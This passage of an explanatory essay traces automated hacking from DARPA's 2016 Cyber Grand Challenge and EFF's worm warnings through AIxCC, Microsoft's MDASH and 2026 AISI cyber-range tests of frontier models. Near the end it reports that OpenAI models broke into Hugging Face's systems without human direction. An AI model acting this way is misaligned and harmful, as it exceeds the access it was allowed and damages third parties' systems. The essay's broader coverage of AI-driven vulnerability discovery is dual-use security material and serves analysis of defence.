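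The comparison with DARPA's driverless car contests is fair as a description of an early prototype, but less useful as a forecast. DARPA ran the car contests three times, so observers could see the rate of progress. No vehicle finished in 2004, Stanley won in 2005, and by 2007 the cars were driving through a mock town. DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge only once, so the 2016 scores can't be compared with later results on the same task. The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software, as *SoK* (2026) describes, so its scores measure something else. Stanley also crossed a real desert, whereas the 2016 machines competed in an environment that DARPA had built for them. Attackers also adapt when defences improve, a problem the cars did not face in the desert.

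Walker also compared the machines to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He told Communications of the ACM that he saw the contest as continuing a line of "reasoning machines" that included Deep Blue and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer. But he was talking about what some descendant of the prototypes might do one day. He compared his own event directly with the 1970 tournament for chess programs, held 27 years before Deep Blue's victory. The 1970 tournament is the better match for 2016, since Mayhem came last against human teams even after the organisers had adapted their contest to the platform Mayhem was built for.

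## Did automated hacking go on to help defenders or attackers?

On 4 August 2016, the day of the final, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an objection to where this research might lead. In it, Nate Cardozo, Peter Eckersley and Jeremy Gillula called the contest "very cool" and agreed with Walker that machines might reduce the attackers' advantage. But they expected tools that would write and launch exploits automatically, and they worried that someone might put one inside a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer.

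The Morris worm spread across the internet in 1988 through a few weaknesses, so administrators could stop it by fixing them. A worm that found new zero-days as it spread would still have other ways in after administrators patched each flaw. EFF thought someone might even create such a worm by accident.

Walker's remedy for fast attacks was to patch software quickly, but many devices don't allow that. Some embedded computers accept new software only through a physical connection. For others, the manufacturer never built a way to send remote updates or has stopped issuing them. A filter on the network could block an attack before it reached such a device, and people close to the contest had told EFF that this might be one of DARPA's long-term aims. But a filter can't read encrypted traffic unless the network's owner intercepts and decrypts it, which creates security problems of its own.

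EFF also argued that automation could make it profitable to attack a great many obscure devices that had never needed good security, and these are often the hardest to patch. An unpopular model of internet thermostat is fairly safe because attacking it isn't worth anyone's time. Suppose finding a flaw in it takes $5,000 of a skilled attacker's time, and there are 2,000 of these thermostats, each worth $1 to the attacker. The attack loses $3,000. If a machine can find the flaw for $50 of computing, the same attack makes $1,950.

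EFF wanted researchers to consider how easily someone could turn their tool into a weapon, whether owners could patch the systems it targeted, and what would happen if the code leaked. Precautions would depend on the risk, from encrypting a disk to working only on machines cut off from all networks. EFF also proposed an "Autonomous Cybersecurity Asilomar Conference", named after the 1975 meeting at which geneticists discussed the safety of their experiments. It did not ask for a ban, partly because plenty of others could do the research anyway.

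EFF judged the Cyber Grand Challenge safe because tools built for DECREE would need significant changes before they could threaten ordinary computers. It was concerned about later contests that might use everyday software.

### Walker's case for sharing

Walker does not appear to have answered EFF directly. Morris's *Automated Hacking Dangerous, Warns Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2016) and ITPro's *Should we be worried about robot bug hunters?* both covered the objection without including a reply from him or DARPA. But DARPA had considered containment well before EFF raised it. When the agency released DECREE in 2014, it presented it as a safe environment for experiments.

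At the awards ceremony, Walker said he expected an "open-technology revolution" to protect commercial software, according to the Department of Defense article. The military would benefit "along with everyone else", since it buys the same products. He also wanted hackers to keep working at DARPA to create shared technology until networks were "secure by default".

Sharing addresses the danger that only attackers and rich governments would own such machines. It doesn't help with devices that nobody can patch, because a freely available bug-finder is then useful mainly to attackers. Walker's 2018 proposal to build a trusted security core into every device addressed that problem better, because it included a channel for remote repair. But it would protect only new devices, and EFF was worried about the ones already in people's homes.

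The conference that EFF wanted seems never to have taken place. The nearest thing to it was a 2017 workshop that led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by researchers at 14 institutions, including EFF and OpenAI. When EFF co-released the report in 2018, it said it was particularly concerned about the combination of AI and insecure computers. But the report also covered physical and political threats, so its scope was much broader than that of the conference, where security researchers would have set rules for their own tools.

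### What the contest left behind

DARPA (2016) released all the code that the machines produced in the final, so that others could take it apart and learn from it. Walker said that openly sharing the data would "help ensure the promise of this automation is achieved". Researchers could also compare their tools on the contest programs, which had known flaws.

Peng, Shoshitaishvili and Payer used these programs in *T-Fuzz* (2018) to test a way to get past checks like the four-byte equation described earlier. When a fuzzer gets stuck at a check, T-Fuzz removes the check, fuzzes the altered program, and then works out whether any crash it finds could also happen in the original. It found bugs in 166 of the contest's binaries, compared with 121 for Driller, which combines fuzzing with symbolic execution, and 105 for the fuzzer AFL. This is good evidence that such checks were keeping fuzzers from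 finding bugs, although the tools may not rank the same way on a web browser as on small contest programs.

Mayhem's builders had founded ForAllSecure to continue developing their technology. Its chief executive, Brumley, wrote in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) that fuzzing found 67 per cent of Mayhem's bugs in the contest and symbolic execution found 33 per cent. Those shares understate symbolic execution's contribution, because it often reached a promising piece of code where a fuzzer then found the bug.

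Brumley also described a study in which Mayhem examined 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux. It found 13,875 new bugs, at 28 cents each, and produced 250 exploits that opened a command shell, at $21 each. Mayhem's methods therefore worked on ordinary software by 2018 at the latest, and DECREE was a weaker barrier than EFF had supposed.

Brumley compared these costs with the $145,000 that a leading hacker won in 2016 for breaking into three web browsers. The comparison is too favourable to Mayhem, because browsers are among the best-defended programs in the world, whereas Mayhem could succeed on whichever of the 37,391 programs were weakest. Fewer than 2 per cent of the new bugs it found led to one of those exploits.

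### The AI Cyber Challenge

AIxCC brought the change that EFF had anticipated, from programs written for a contest to software that people use. Its rules also put more weight on repair:

| | Cyber Grand Challenge | AI Cyber Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Small services written for DECREE | Modified copies of real open-source projects |
| What the machines received | Compiled programs | Source code |
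| How they competed | By attacking rivals and defending their own programs | By finding and patching flaws in the organisers' copies |

The organisers put new flaws into the copied projects, so no person or AI model could have seen them before. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode about the results, programme manager Andrew Carney said many people were already working on automated discovery. He wanted the contest to fill the gap in producing patches.

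The entrants could also use large language models, AI systems trained on text and code. A fuzzer tests a program by running it, whereas a language model can read the source code and detect that a function copies a name without checking its length. It can also suggest the missing line of code. Its output may be wrong, so a system still has to run the program to confirm the flaw and test the repair.

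Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office behind the contest, said that two years earlier competitors had expected traditional program analysis to win, but they changed their minds as they built their systems. One of them, Tyler Nighswander of third-placed Theori, had been on the team behind Mayhem, which won in 2016. He called the new contest "a massive shift in what I think is possible". His team had been confident of finding planted flaws, but was surprised when its system also found real ones that the software's maintainers didn't know about.

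The final covered 54 million lines of code with 70 planted flaws. Together, the teams found 54 of the flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 zero-days in the original software and patched 11. Fisher said a successful task took 45 minutes and cost about $152 on average.

These are impressive results for real software, but they are combined totals, so any single system may have fallen well short of them. The teams found 72 planted and real flaws in all and patched 54, leaving a quarter unpatched. The $152 also leaves out the time a maintainer would need to review the work and release an update.

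Reliability was also still a worry, since a single bad line of code could have ruined two years of work. Taesoo Kim, who led the winning Team Atlanta, said the team found a serious fault in its own system six hours before the deadline and was fixing it at five in the morning.

### Giving the machines away

Teams had to release their systems as open source to collect their prize money. DARPA announced four releases with the results in August 2025, and the other three followed by late September. Trail of Bits, which placed second, also released a version that runs on a laptop. DARPA offered each finalist up to $200,000 more for applying the technology to software in critical infrastructure.

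These systems analyse the kinds of open-source projects that hospitals and utilities depend on, so EFF's questions apply to them much more directly than to the 2016 machines. An attacker could run one of these systems on such a project and keep the results secret. The attacker would still have to turn crashes into working exploits, which Mechanical Phish often failed to do in 2016.

Before the release, Carney dismissed the possibility that adversaries would take advantage of the tools, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, was more cautious when he announced the results, saying that adversaries were already using AI to strengthen their attacks and that defenders needed an edge. His is the better argument, since withholding the seven systems would not have taken general-purpose AI models away from attackers. But it doesn't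 show that defenders gain more from the release than attackers do.

Kim and several teammates have since joined Microsoft, where he leads the FORGE (Frontier Offensive Research & Generative Exploitation) lab. In the Microsoft interview *From research to reality*, he describes how lessons from AIxCC shaped MDASH, the company's system for finding flaws and proposing fixes. Team Atlanta had used more than 100 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, on one OpenAI model alone.

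MDASH uses over 100 specialised AI agents, each looking for a narrow kind of flaw, because a model with too many instructions gets distracted. A general model runs alongside them and catches more than half of the bugs, mostly shallow ones. Other agents then debate each finding. One argues, as a developer would, that the program is behaving as intended, and another argues as an attacker would. Finally, MDASH tries to prove the flaw exists by building an input that triggers it, such as a PDF file that crashes a PDF viewer.

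Kim said that conventional tools can trace how data moves through a program far more cheaply than a language model can, so MDASH's agents use them where possible. He also said that the system still handles some flaws badly, including side channels, where a program gives away a secret through, for example, the time it takes to respond. In 2018, Brumley had used side channels as an example of what human attackers could invent and machines would miss.

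FORGE's next goal is to generate full exploits automatically. Kim wants them for defence, because if Microsoft has a working exploit, it can apply the patch and check objectively whether the exploit still works. That is a sound test, but it requires building the tool that EFF warned about. Whether this kind of research serves attack or defence depends mostly on who controls the machine and what they do with its results.

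### Attack and defence in 2026

The best measurements of AI attackers come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on mock company networks. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI says a newer version of the model later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the institute's other simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

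AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate route in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

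| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

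AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. Safeguards offer less protection on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The US standards agency NIST found that one of these, Kimi K3, completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. It cautioned that this older range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI later found a narrower gap but warned that this might not hold for the latest jumps in capability.

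Real products are harder to hack. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large improvements on easy, medium and hard tasks, but neither Astra nor the model it was compared with solved any tasks in the top category, "Elite". Even so, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that in July the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any human directing them to.

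On the defenders' side, Kim said that Windows developers had used MDASH to find vulnerabilities much faster. Microsoft has since built it into the process that checks code before release, which clearly helps defenders because flaws removed at that stage never reach attackers. But Kim didn't say how many flaws had been fixed, so this progress can't be compared with AISI's results. In AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also recommend using AI to detect and investigate attacks and to automate the response. They write of helping organisations "retain a defender advantage", whereas Walker had started out believing that attackers were ahead.

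The security leaders who spoke to Otto in March shared Walker's view of the balance between attackers and defenders. Kevin Mandia predicted "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two". Alex Stamos said that AI companies already had thousands of bugs they lacked the capacity to verify or patch, and that each new generation of models might find hundreds more in the same basic software. Both men work for security companies and so stand to gain from the alarm, but the problem they describe follows from arithmetic. If models find 300 real flaws a week in a project whose maintainers can fix 100, the backlog grows by 200 a week, and an attacker with a similar model can find many of the same flaws.

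Stamos thought much of the software underneath the internet might need rebuilding, and said nobody was doing it. He was less sure how soon AI would write exploits that get past the protections in modern processors, and guessed six months to a year. The Zero Energy results came about eight months later. They don't settle that forecast, since a model can break into a company network without writing such an exploit, but they support his wider warning about the speed of progress.

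For now, automated hacking probably favours attackers wherever repairs are slow. Companies like Microsoft, which own their code and can send updates to their users, can benefit most from automated bug-finding. A volunteer maintainer with a long queue of reports benefits less, and the owner of a thermostat that can't take updates hardly benefits at all.
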